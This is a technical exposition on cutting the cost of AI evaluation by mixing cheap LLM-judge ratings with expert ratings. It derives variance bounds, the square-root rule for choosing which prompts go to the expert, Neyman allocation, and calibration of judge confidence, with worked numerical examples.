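Early attempts saved much less than half the cost of evaluation. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined crowd workers' judgments with the automatic metrics of the time, such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap in wording with a reference answer. They collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Although they treated the metrics as free, the cost fell by only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was 0.31, partly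 because ROUGE gave low scores to many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

Those metrics are obsolete, but the paper also identified a limit that better judges do not remove. Human raters disagree with one another, and no cheap rater can predict the random part of a person's rating. Chaganty and colleagues wrote the saving as

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is now the correlation with the average of many human ratings, and γ is the variance among people rating the same response divided by the variance of that average from one response to another. For the overall quality of summaries, the two variances were equal, so γ was 1. Even a perfect metric could then do no better than halve the number of human ratings, and one with a correlation of 0.707 would save a quarter of them. When the researchers asked workers to correct each summary and measured the amount of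 editing, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the ceiling to a factor of 3.8. Each judgment, however, cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the expert on at least half the prompts, but no more often than the system it judges gives acceptable responses. The cheap ratings can then never be worth more than doubling the number of expert ratings. This result applies to ratings of 0 or 1, and to any unbiased estimate based on a random sample of expert ratings and any number of cheap ones.

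The assumption describes a new model that is better at a task than the older model judging it, provided that judging is about as hard as doing the task. It also implies that the judge disagrees with the expert at least as often as the system fails, which is more often than the break-even condition on MSE allows. Without tuning, such a judge would be useless, so any saving comes from giving its ratings less weight. The bound also leaves out the price of those ratings. If each one costs 1% of the expert's price, the greatest possible saving falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.65, by the derivation above.

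The actual saving can be far below the bound. If the judge grades by comparing answers with its own, and the system is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too, the saving is at most a factor of 1.125. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the ceiling from real ratings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and passed 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, and Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of 2 when judging Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system, so it still applies to a stronger judge if the systems under evaluation have improved as much.

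This ceiling rises when judging an answer is easier than producing one. If the cheap rater makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling is 2/ε. In the running example, the cheap rater errs on 10% of prompts and the system on 20%, so ε is one half and the ceiling is 4. The actual correlation allows a factor of only 1.8 if all the disagreements are misses, 1.9 if they are evenly split, and 2.4 if they are all false alarms.

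The theorem assumes that the evaluator learns the judge's error rates only from the ratings, so outside knowledge about the judge is another way around it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in its estimate. It uses a constrained form of maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Reliable limits on the judge's error rates could reduce the number of expert ratings needed to below the theorem's minimum, but wrong limits would bring back the bias that the corrected mean was meant to remove.

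The theorem also does not cover policies that ask the expert more often about some prompts than others. Dorner and colleagues say such policies might do somewhat better. They looked for signs of this by treating the 57 subjects of MMLU as separate groups. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the ceiling stayed below 2 in every subject. The ceiling exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

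These figures compare using the judge with running an expert-only study of the same subject. They leave out what an evaluator gains by moving expert ratings from subjects where the judge is reliable to those where it isn't. If the theorem's assumption holds in every group, the gain is still at most a factor of 2 over an expert-only study that also divides its ratings among the groups in the best way. The gain over a plain random sample of expert ratings can be larger. In the running example, the best uniform rate without tuning makes $10,000 go as far as $13,800 spent on experts alone, compared with $19,700 for the earlier probabilities of 10% on easy prompts and 25% on hard ones.

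## Asking the expert more often on hard prompts

The earlier probabilities of 10% on easy prompts and 25% on hard ones were round numbers, but they still beat the best uniform rate by a wide margin. The best probabilities depend on the conditional error u(x). In practice the evaluator has to predict u(x), as the next section explains, but the rule for turning u(x) into a query probability is easier to derive if we assume u(x) is known.

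### The square-root rule

The evaluator again wants the smallest possible product of the average cost per prompt and the variance per contribution:

(c_h · E[π(X)] + c_g) · (Var(H) − MSE + E[u(X)/π(X)]).

Suppose the evaluator raises the query probability slightly, by δ, on one kind of prompt. The extra cost per prompt is c_h · δ, whatever the kind. The term u/π falls by about u · δ/π². If u/π² is larger for hard prompts than for easy ones, the evaluator can move some probability from easy prompts to hard ones and reduce the variance at no cost. No such improvement is left once u/π² is the same for every prompt, which means that

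π(x) = γ · √u(x)

for some constant γ, the scale factor. In the running example, the raters disagree 16 times as often on hard prompts as on easy ones, so the expert should see hard prompts four times as often.

To find γ, put this rule into the product above. The cost per prompt becomes c_h · γ · E[√u] + c_g, and the variance becomes Var(H) − MSE + E[√u]/γ. After multiplying out, the terms that contain γ are

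E[√u] · [c_h · (Var(H) − MSE) · γ + c_g/γ].

This has the same form as the expression for the uniform rate, a·γ + b/γ, and is smallest at

γ = √[(c_g/c_h)/(Var(H) − MSE)].

The best uniform rate p* is this same γ times √MSE. A prompt with average conditional error therefore has the same query probability under both policies. The policy that varies by prompt sends harder prompts to the expert more often than the uniform policy does, and easier ones less often.

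In the example, γ is √(0.01/0.06) = 0.408. The square roots of the two disagreement rates are 0.158 and 0.632, so the evaluator asks the expert about 6.5% of easy prompts and 25.8% of hard ones. The expert rates 10.3% of prompts overall, and the average cost per prompt is $2.27. The $10,000 budget covers about 4,410 prompts and 456 expert ratings, half of them on hard prompts. The variance of a contribution is 0.06 + 0.253/0.408 = 0.68, so the standard error is √(0.68/4,410), or 1.24 percentage points, compared with 1.52 points at the best uniform rate.

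The evaluator buys slightly fewer expert ratings than under the uniform policy (456 instead of 464) but covers about 820 more prompts. The same pattern holds whenever no probability reaches 1. The average of √u is never larger than √MSE, so the average query probability is never higher than p*.

### Capping the probability at 1

The formula γ · √u(x) can exceed 1, and so fail to be a valid probability, if cheap ratings are relatively expensive or the errors on some prompts are very large. Proposition 2 of Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore adds a threshold τ. Every prompt with √u(x) above τ goes to the expert, and the others go with probability γ · √u(x). Zrnic and Candès had used the same proportional form but had not worked out the best policy when probabilities are capped at 1.

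Sending some prompts to the expert every time changes the best γ for the rest. Those prompts add a fixed amount to the average cost, just as the cheap ratings do. They also no longer add any variance from the draw, so their errors drop out of the MSE. Making both changes in the formula for γ gives

γ(τ) = √[(c_g/c_h + P(u > τ²)) / (Var(H) − E[u; u ≤ τ²])],

where P(u > τ²) is the share of prompts above the threshold and E[u; u ≤ τ²] is the part of the MSE that comes from prompts at or below it. If this value is greater than 1/τ, the evaluator uses 1/τ instead, which keeps every probability at or below 1. The evaluator also uses 1/τ if the denominator is zero or negative.

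The evaluator can find the best τ with a grid search, which means trying a range of values, because no formula gives it. For each value, the evaluator calculates γ(τ), the resulting probabilities, and the product of cost and variance, and keeps the τ with the smallest product. When ratings are 0 or 1, √u(x) also lies between 0 and 1, so a hundred evenly spaced values are enough.

The running example has only two kinds of prompt, so the search comes down to three policies:

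- With τ at 0.632 or above, no prompt is over the threshold. This is the policy just described, with a standard error of 1.24 points.
- With τ between 0.158 and 0.632, every hard prompt goes to the expert. The formula gives γ = √(0.21/0.14) = 1.22, so 19.4% of easy prompts go too, and the standard error is 1.33 points.
- With τ below 0.158, every prompt goes to the expert, and the standard error is 1.80 points, slightly above the expert-only study's 1.79 because of the price of the cheap ratings.

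Always asking the expert about hard prompts removes the noise that the random draw adds, but it raises the average cost per prompt from $2.27 to $7.30. The budget then covers only about 1,370 prompts, so ordinary variation between prompts matters more. The evaluator does better by asking about a quarter of the hard prompts in a sample three times as large.

As long as the MSE is below Var(H), the cap matters only if some prompts have

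u(x) > (c_h/c_g) · (Var(H) − MSE),

which follows from setting γ · √u(x) to 1. In the example the right-hand side is 100 × 0.06 = 6, far above the highest possible disagreement rate. The cap would start to matter if the cheap rating cost $3 instead of $0.20. Since the cost of running the system counts as part of c_g, an evaluator testing an AI agent that costs a few dollars per task could easily be in this position. Every hard task would then go to the expert, because each new task is expensive and it pays to learn as much as possible from the tasks already run.

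Asking the expert more often on hard prompts also raises the price at which cheap ratings are worth buying. When a cheap rating costs $4, sending the same share of easy and hard prompts to the expert gives a standard error of 1.90 points at best, which is worse than using expert ratings alone. Sending all of the hard prompts and 27% of the easy ones to the expert lowers it to 1.62 points. In the example, the most the evaluator should pay for a cheap rating rises from $2.34 to about $6.70.

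### Why not ask in proportion to the error itself?

Making the query probability proportional to u(x), so that a prompt with 16 times the disagreement rate is 16 times as likely to reach the expert, gains nothing over a uniform rate. The following proof is not in the paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let the average query probability be p, so that π(x) = p · u(x)/MSE. Then u(x)/π(x) equals MSE/p for every prompt, and so does its average. A uniform rate of p gives the same average and costs the same. The result holds as long as no probability reaches 1.

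With the same number of expert ratings as the best uniform policy, the proportional rule would send 3.2% of easy prompts and 51.6% of hard ones to the expert. Because the expert sees so few easy prompts, each disagreement found there counts 31 times. The average of u/π is 0.77 under both policies. Hard prompts contribute 0.62 of that and easy prompts 0.15 under the uniform policy, and the proportional rule reverses these amounts. Under the square-root rule, each kind of prompt contributes 0.31.

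| Policy | Easy prompts sent | Hard prompts sent | Prompts | Expert ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 100% | 100% | 500 | 500 | 1.79 |
| Best uniform rate | 12.9% | 12.9% | 3,590 | 464 | 1.52 |
| In proportion to u(x) | 3.2% | 51.6% | 3,590 | 464 | 1.52 |
| Every hard prompt | 19.4% | 100% | 1,370 | 486 | 1.33 |
| In proportion to √u(x) | 6.5% | 25.8% | 4,410 | 456 | 1.24 |

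More generally, if the query probability is proportional to u(x) raised to some power a, the powers a and 1 − a give the same variance for the same number of expert ratings. The variance is lowest at a = 1/2. A power above 1 gives higher variance than ignoring u(x).

This matters in practice because authors define "uncertainty" differently. Zrnic and Candès also write u(x), but they use it for the model's best guess of the absolute gap |H − G|, and they set the query probability in proportion to it. If ratings can take many values, the typical absolute gap is close to the square root of the expected squared gap, so their rule is close to the square-root rule. If ratings are 0 or 1, the absolute and squared gaps are the same, so their rule is proportional to the expected squared gap, not its square root.

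For two-valued labels, the method was introduced with the uncertainty measure 2 · min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of the labels. This is twice the predicted chance that the more likely label is wrong. If the probabilities are accurate and the cheap rating is the more likely label, asking the expert with probability proportional to this measure is no better than asking at random. The evaluator should use the square root of the measure instead.

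### Neyman allocation and bins

Survey statisticians have known a version of this rule since 1934, when Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the strata of a population, such as its regions or age groups. The best number for each stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a paper on labeling administrative records with AI models, states that if a separate random draw decides whether a person reads each text, minimizing the variance gives Neyman's allocation, with each probability capped at 1.

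That study also weights each text by the dollar value of the records that share it, so the query probability is proportional to that value times the square root of the predicted squared error. An evaluator who gives some failures more weight, perhaps because they could injure a patient, can likewise multiply √u(x) by the prompt's weight.

Evaluators can also apply Neyman's rule directly, by sorting prompts into bins. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed this approach for cheap and human ratings. Adapted to error scores, which are the evaluator's predictions of u(x), it works as follows:

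1. Give every prompt a cheap rating and an error score.
2. Sort the prompts by error score and divide them into bins.
3. Estimate σ, the standard deviation of the gap H − G, for each bin.
4. Divide the expert ratings among the bins in proportion to each bin's share of prompts times its σ.
5. Draw exactly that number of prompts at random from each bin and send them to the expert.
6. Average the gaps within each bin, weight these averages by the bins' shares of prompts, and add the result to the average cheap rating.

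Step 4 is Proposition 3 of Fisch and colleagues, who also allow a separate tuning factor λ for each bin. They take the total number of expert ratings as given, so the evaluator must still use prices to decide how many to buy.

Drawing a fixed number of prompts from each bin has an advantage over drawing each prompt separately. If the cheap rater is too harsh by the same amount throughout a bin, a few expert ratings measure that error, and it adds no further noise. The noise therefore depends on the variance of the gap within the bin, σ², rather than on the expected squared gap, u. The two are equal only if false alarms and misses balance within the bin.

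Suppose all the disagreements in the example are false alarms and the easy and hard prompts form two bins. The variance formula for the corrected mean still applies, with σ² in place of u. The standard error is then 1.13 points under Neyman's allocation and 1.30 under equal rates, compared with 1.24 and 1.52 for separate draws. If false alarms and misses are instead equally common in each bin, the bins give the same standard errors as separate draws.

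Fisch and colleagues used simulated ratings to test when sorting into bins helps. They used two equally large bins and outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The cheap ratings were the outcomes plus a bias and random noise. When the two bins had the same bias and noise, sorting neither helped nor hurt. When only the biases differed, sorting gave much narrower intervals, whereas ordinary prediction-powered inference was barely better than human ratings alone. The bins were equally noisy in that test, so there was no reason to move human ratings from one to the other. When the noise differed, sorting helped again, and Neyman's allocation narrowed the intervals further.

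Sorting prompts into bins is a safe first step. Fisch and colleagues prove that in large samples it does not increase the variance of an estimated mean, provided the expert ratings are spread over the bins in proportion to their size. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues state that, for a fixed number of labels, Neyman's allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is at least as precise as a simple random sample.

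The position of Neyman's allocation in that ordering depends on knowing the standard deviations. Fogliato and colleagues warn that with wrong values it can be less precise than a simple random sample. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested allocations based on a judge's own confidence. The mean squared error of the estimate fell by up to 49.5% for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but rose by up to 71.7% for the others.

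The evaluator also has to decide how many bins to use and where to set their boundaries. In their tests on real data, Fisch and colleagues grouped prompts by the cheap rater's score into ten bins of equal size. Fogliato and colleagues recommend grouping the predicted ratings with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that puts similar values in the same group. They prove that this is the best division for proportional allocation without a correction, if the predictions are accurate.

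Using too many bins leaves too few expert ratings per bin. Liu and colleagues had 100 human labels on the preference dataset HelpSteer3. When they split each of its four task groups into ten bins, 30 of the 40 bins received only two labels. Five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate. An evaluator who instead draws each prompt separately with probability π(x) = γ · √u(x) doesn't have to choose a number of bins. This method also works when prompts arrive one at a time and the evaluator can't sort them in advance.

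Angelopoulos and colleagues take the idea one step further and ask which prompts the evaluator should rate at all. The evaluator could include certain kinds of prompt more often than they occur in the population and reduce their weight in the average to compensate. For fixed query probabilities, the best frequency for each kind is its natural frequency times the square root of

E[H² + (1/π(x) − 1) · (H − G)² | x].

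This approach favors prompts that are likely to produce failures and prompts on which the raters are likely to disagree. The researchers suggest applying it to a few broad groups of prompts but have not tested it.

### How much the rule gains

The size of the gain depends on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. A simple formula, which follows from the derivation above, measures this for the case where no probability reaches the cap. At the best γ, the product of cost and variance is

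(√c_h · E[√u] + √(c_g · (Var(H) − MSE)))².

The corresponding expression for the uniform policy has √MSE in place of E[√u]. If cheap ratings are nearly free, the terms with c_g vanish, and dividing one product by the other gives

active variance / uniform variance = (E[√u])²/E[u] = 1 − Var(√u)/E[u].

The second equality holds because E[u] = (E[√u])² + Var(√u). If u(x) is the same for every prompt, Var(√u) is zero and the active policy gains nothing.

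In the example, E[√u] is 0.253 and the ratio is 0.253²/0.10 = 0.64, so the uniform policy would need 1.56 times as many expert ratings for the same precision. At the example's actual prices, the ratio rises to 0.66 because the active policy does not reduce the cost of the cheap ratings. With the square-root rule, $10,000 gives the same precision as about $20,800 spent on the expert-only study.

Errors on the easy prompts strongly affect the ratio. If the cheap rater never erred there, the evaluator could send only hard prompts to the expert. The ratio would then be 0.20, the share of prompts that are hard, and the evaluator would need one fifth as many expert ratings. A disagreement rate of just 0.5% on easy prompts doubles the ratio to 0.40, and a rate of 5% raises it to 0.78. Even rare errors require some checking when they could be on any of four fifths of the prompts. Real evaluations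 won't reach 0.20, because every prompt needs some chance of going to the expert.

The effect on a decision can be larger than you would expect from the change in the standard error. Suppose the developer claims that the system fails on 16% of prompts, when the true rate is 20%. The evaluator runs a two-sided test at the 5% level and rejects the claim if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 16%. With the same $10,000 budget, the chance of rejecting the false claim is about 61% for the expert-only study, 75% for the best uniform policy, and 90% for the active policy. Reaching 90% would cost about $21,000 with experts alone and $15,200 with the uniform policy.

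### Simulated ratings

Angelopoulos and colleagues studied the gain using artificial ratings whose properties they could set exactly. They calculated the best policies from the true values, so their results show what the method can achieve when the evaluator knows u(x) for every prompt. They compared policies by the error ratio, which is the mean squared error of one policy's estimate divided by that of another with the same budget.

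In one set of simulations, the expert ratings followed a normal distribution. The researchers drew u for each prompt from a gamma distribution, which is never negative and can have a long tail of large values, and they set the cheap rating to H + √u. This let them change the variance of the expert ratings, the average error and the spread of the errors independently. They varied three quantities:

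- As the MSE rose, the active policy lost its advantage over the expert-only policy. How quickly it did so depended on Var(H), and once the MSE was large relative to Var(H), the advantage disappeared.
- As the variance of u rose with the MSE held fixed, the active policy pulled ahead of the uniform one. With almost no variation in u the two were equally good, and with a lot of variation the active policy had a large advantage.
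- As the cost ratio rose, the advantage over experts alone shrank. The active policy was most effective when cheap ratings cost far less than expert ones.

The gain formula indicates the size of the effect in the second result. When errors are gamma-distributed and cheap ratings are nearly free, the active policy has 79% of the uniform policy's variance if the standard deviation of u equals its mean, and 25% if the variance of u is ten times the square of its mean.

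In the other set, ratings were 0 or 1, as in the running example. The researchers drew a disagreement probability for each prompt from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, then flipped the expert rating with that probability to get the cheap rating. More variation in u again helped the active policy greatly. The higher the MSE, the more variation the policy needed to improve much on using experts alone.

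With enough variation, the active policy was useful even when the MSE exceeded Var(H) and the best uniform policy was to ask the expert every time. The same can happen in the running example if failures are rarer. Suppose the system fails on 5% of prompts, so Var(H) is 0.0475, while the raters still disagree on 2.5% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones. No uniform rate below 100% beats using the expert alone. The policy found by the grid search for τ sends every hard prompt and 44% of easy ones to the expert, and its standard error is 0.91 points, compared with 0.97 for the expert-only study.

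But gains are harder to achieve with binary ratings than with normally distributed ones, because a cheap rating of 0 or 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. The normal simulations can include a few prompts with very large errors, where an expert rating is very valuable. With binary ratings, the variance of u can't exceed MSE · (1 − MSE). Angelopoulos and colleagues put the lowest possible error ratio, relative to experts alone, close to the cheap rater's disagreement rate. Their formula gives 0.097 for the running example, where the disagreement rate is 0.10. An evaluator could reach this minimum only by knowing exactly which cheap ratings were wrong, and would then not need an expert.

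We get a more realistic limit if the evaluator reverses the cheap rater's ratings on prompts where the rater is known to be wrong more than half the time. The reversed ratings are right more than half the time, and reversing them doesn't bias the corrected mean. The disagreement rate u(x) therefore never needs to exceed one half for any group of prompts that the evaluator can recognize. Then √u(x) is at least √2 · u(x), and the gain formula implies that the active variance is at least 2 · MSE times the uniform variance. In the example this limit is 0.20, and the actual ratio is 0.64. Some of the largest gains in the binary simulations depend on disagreement rates near 1, which an evaluator could remove by reversing the ratings.

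The researchers also describe a tension between accuracy and active selection: a more accurate cheap rater's errors vary less, so the active policy has less room to improve on the uniform one. Judging by the gain formula, this effect seems modest. The gain depends on the variance of √u relative to the MSE, and this ratio can be high even for an accurate rater if its few errors are concentrated. If the cheap rater in the example made a tenth as many errors on both kinds of prompt, the ratio of active to uniform variance would still be 0.64 with free cheap ratings and 0.73 at the example's prices. But switching from the uniform to the active policy would reduce the standard error by much less in absolute terms, from 0.62 to 0.53 points rather than from 1.52 to 1.24.

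## Predicting where the cheap rater will be wrong

The square-root rule uses the conditional error u(x). The evaluator has to replace u(x) with an error score based only on information available before the expert sees the prompt. Knowing what makes a response hard for a model to judge helps the evaluator find a good score.

### Why some prompts are harder to judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen judges with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict. One of the sixteen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost 277 times as much per judgment as JEV. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6's accuracy where the verdict could be found directly in the text, such as when checking an answer against a supplied document. Where the judge had to work something out, JEV trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on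 mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Programming included both kinds of task. Both judges almost always spotted bugs that were visible in the code, but JEV trailed by 21 points when the judge had to trace what the code would do.

An item's length mattered less than the number of steps to check. On two of the benchmarks, the gap between JEV and GPT-6 was about the same for short and long items. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems with objectively correct answers, the gap grew from 11 points on the shortest third of items to 22 on the longest third.

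Style can also mislead a judge. When two answers were written in the same style, JEV picked the better one 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell by less than two points.

In pairwise comparisons, two answers may be so close that an irrelevant detail, such as which one comes first, decides the verdict. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict on 3.7% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly ordinary chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and on 11.1% of pairs from JudgeBench. It changed GPT-6's verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs.

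Judges also do badly when they have nothing to check a response against. When asked whether long answers contained invented facts, JEV and two GPT models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They reached 69% to 70% on summaries that came with the source document, although the two sets of texts differed in other ways. We expect similar trouble on topics that are rare in a judge's training data.

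### Disagreement among experts

Some of the gap between the ratings is not the cheap rater's fault. Suppose a share a of the expert panel would call a response a failure, and the evaluator asks one expert at random. For a given cheap rating G, the expected squared gap is

u(x) = (G − a)² + a(1 − a).

A better cheap rater can reduce (G − a)² but not a(1 − a). If seven in ten experts would call the response a failure, a cheap rater that must answer 0 or 1 will disagree with the expert at least 30% of the time. If it can give fractions, its best rating is 0.7, which leaves an expected squared gap of 0.21 between its rating and the expert's.

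The physicians in the German study by Philipp and colleagues agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61. If the experts in the running example were interchangeable and agreed equally well, the average of a(1 − a) would be (1 − 0.61) × Var(H), or 0.062. Even a cheap rater that predicted the panel's split exactly on every prompt would therefore have an MSE of 0.062, compared with 0.10 for the rater in the example.

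The square-root rule still sends contested prompts to the expert more often, because their outcomes are hard to predict. An error score should therefore reflect expert disagreement as well as the cheap rater's mistakes.

Expert mistakes enter u(x) in the same way. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck disputed labels without seeing the judges' verdicts. In a sample of 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the original label on 26 items. The team member found that the evidence did not support the original label on 24 of them.

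Asking several experts about each contested prompt may be too few to compare models reliably. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research study of how many people should rate each item. The researchers used existing ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related posts to simulate comparisons between two models. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and looked for designs that reliably detected a real difference between the models. The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten.

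The best balance of items and raters depended on the metric. Adding items helped more than adding raters when measuring how often a model matched the majority vote, but capturing the full range of opinion required more raters per item. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

For an average failure rate, one expert per prompt is best as long as prompts are plentiful. If the evaluator buys n expert ratings and no cheap ones, and collects k ratings on each prompt, the variance of the mean is

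(k · Var(a) + E[a(1 − a)])/n,

which is smallest at k = 1. With the physicians' level of agreement, 500 ratings of 500 different prompts give the familiar standard error of 1.79 points, but five ratings on each of 100 prompts give 3.3 points. Evaluators do need several ratings per prompt if their target is the majority verdict. A response that 30% of experts would reject adds 0.3 to the expected total of single ratings but nothing to the number of majority failures.

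### Four kinds of error score

The table lists the main options for ratings of 0 or 1. Here g is the cheap rater's probability that the response is a failure, c is its stated chance that its verdict is right, and m is the share of several cheap ratings that flag a failure.

| Error score | Formula | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | g(1 − g) | None | High confidence in a wrong verdict |
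| Stated confidence | 1 − c | A few words of output | Nearly all values close to 1 |
| Disagreement among cheap ratings | m(1 − m) | One more cheap rating per repeat | A mistake that all the ratings share |
| Trained error model | Predicted (H − G)² | Past expert ratings | New topics or systems |

The formula g(1 − g) follows from the definition of variance. If the expert finds a failure with probability g and the evaluator uses g as the cheap rating, the expected squared gap between the two ratings is g(1 − g)² + (1 − g)g² = g(1 − g), which is highest at g = 0.5. If the evaluator rounds the cheap rating to 0 or 1, the expected squared gap is the smaller of g and 1 − g.

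For ratings on a longer scale, such as 1 to 5, Zrnic and Candès base their uncertainty measure on the probability of the most likely rating. This measure treats an error of one point like an error of four. An evaluator with a probability for every rating can calculate the expected squared gap directly.

### Calibration and Platt scaling

These formulas work only if the rater's probabilities are calibrated. A rater is calibrated if, among the prompts to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of failure, about 80% are failures. Raw probabilities from language models are often miscalibrated, but evaluators can adjust them using a modest number of expert ratings.

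Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, replaces g with

σ(a · logit(g) + b),

where logit(g) = ln(g/(1 − g)) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the result back into a probability. Here a and b are two numbers that the evaluator chooses to fit the expert ratings. A value of a below 1 pulls the probabilities toward the middle, and b shifts them all up or down.

Suppose a judge has rated 200 prompts that also have expert ratings. It gave 50 prompts a failure probability of 0.95 and the other 150 a probability of 0.05. The expert found 35 failures among the 50 (70%) and 6 among the 150 (4%), so the judge's probabilities were much too high for the first group and about right for the second. The raw error score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for every prompt, so an evaluator relying on it would treat them all alike.

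Platt scaling fits these results with a = 0.68 and b = −1.17, which turns 0.95 into 0.70 and 0.05 into 0.04. The error scores become 0.21 for flagged prompts and 0.038 for the others. The ratio of their square roots is 2.3, so the expert should see flagged prompts 2.3 times as often as the others. Replacing cheap ratings of 0 or 1 with the calibrated probabilities also lowers the average squared gap on these prompts from 0.105 to 0.081.

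Temperature scaling is a simpler adjustment that divides logit(g) by a single number T. It would move 0.95 and 0.05 equally far toward 0.5, so in this example all the prompts would still have the same error score. But when there are few expert ratings, one number is easier to estimate than two.

Besides good calibration, the evaluator needs a score that ranks prompts by how likely the judge is to be wrong. A judge that reports 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the evaluator choose which prompts to send to the expert. If the score is based on confidence in the verdict, neither kind of scaling can improve the ranking, because both keep the prompts in the same order.

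### How well confidence predicts errors

Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Li and colleagues report these values for single judgments, where confidence is the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict:

| Benchmark | JEV | GPT-6 |
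|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| JudgeBench | 0.745 | 0.907 |
| HaluEval | 0.827 | 0.831 |

GPT-6 had to state its probabilities as part of its answer, so stated confidence can be informative. This differs from Lail's finding that a judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. How informative confidence is seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. On the long answers without a source document, JEV's AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, although its average confidence was 0.91.

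We can check how well such scores predict errors by grouping the 4,850 judgments from the three benchmarks by JEV's confidence. The paper reports two of the resulting error rates, and the other two can be calculated from its counts.

| JEV's confidence | Share of judgments | Wrong according to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 0.9 to below 1 | 29% | 10% |
| 0.6 to below 0.9 | 18% | 29% |
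| Below 0.6 | 4% | 45% |

Putting these error rates into the gain formula from the previous section gives a ratio of about 0.76. If cheap ratings were nearly free, setting the expert-rating rate separately for each of these four groups would reduce the variance by about a quarter compared with the best uniform rate. The ratio in the running example was 0.64, so that example somewhat overstates what confidence alone can achieve.

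A more accurate judge isn't necessarily less confident when it's wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge on RewardBench, but its confidence was at least 0.9 in 53% of its wrong verdicts there and 68% of its wrong verdicts on JudgeBench. For JEV, the shares were 21% and 12%. Evaluators who choose a cheap rater by accuracy alone may therefore lose some of the benefit of directing the expert to the rater's likely errors.

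Other studies have looked at calibration. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* covered 14 judge models on JudgeBench, a 2025 evaluation that scored three ways of measuring confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the expected calibration error. This measure groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of verdicts. A value of 0.20 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. The table shows the range across six judges, all versions of Llama or Qwen.

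| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.07–0.21 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.02–0.08 |
| PPE Preference | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.31 | 0.04–0.09 |
| JudgeBench | 0.11–0.26 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.05–0.14 |
| RewardBench | 0.01–0.08 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.07–0.19 |

Stated confidence looks excellent on RewardBench and poor elsewhere. The researchers explain that RewardBench is easy for these judges, so a judge that is nearly always confident is also nearly always right.

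Angelopoulos and colleagues used g(1 − g) as the error score in their tests on real ratings. An ideal policy that used the actual squared gap on each prompt often did much better. No error score could match that policy, because it depends on knowing which cheap ratings are wrong, but the researchers also concluded that their scores were far from perfect.

### Disagreement among cheap ratings

If a judge gives no usable probability, the evaluator can run it several times and see how often its verdicts differ. The table shows that this is not reliably better than asking for its confidence, and ten ratings per prompt would raise the price in the running example from $0.20 to $2.00. Even if the ten ratings gave u(x) exactly, the active policy's standard error would be 1.48 points, hardly better than the 1.52 points of the best uniform rate with a single cheap rating. Repeated sampling makes sense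 only if the judge costs very little or if combining its verdicts also makes the cheap rating more accurate.

For pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can run the judge once in each order. Li and colleagues found that averaging the two results raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5. Averaging didn't help JEV, which rarely changed its verdict when its confidence was high. JEV's verdict changed with the order on only three of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9, compared with 46% of pairs where its confidence was below 0.6.

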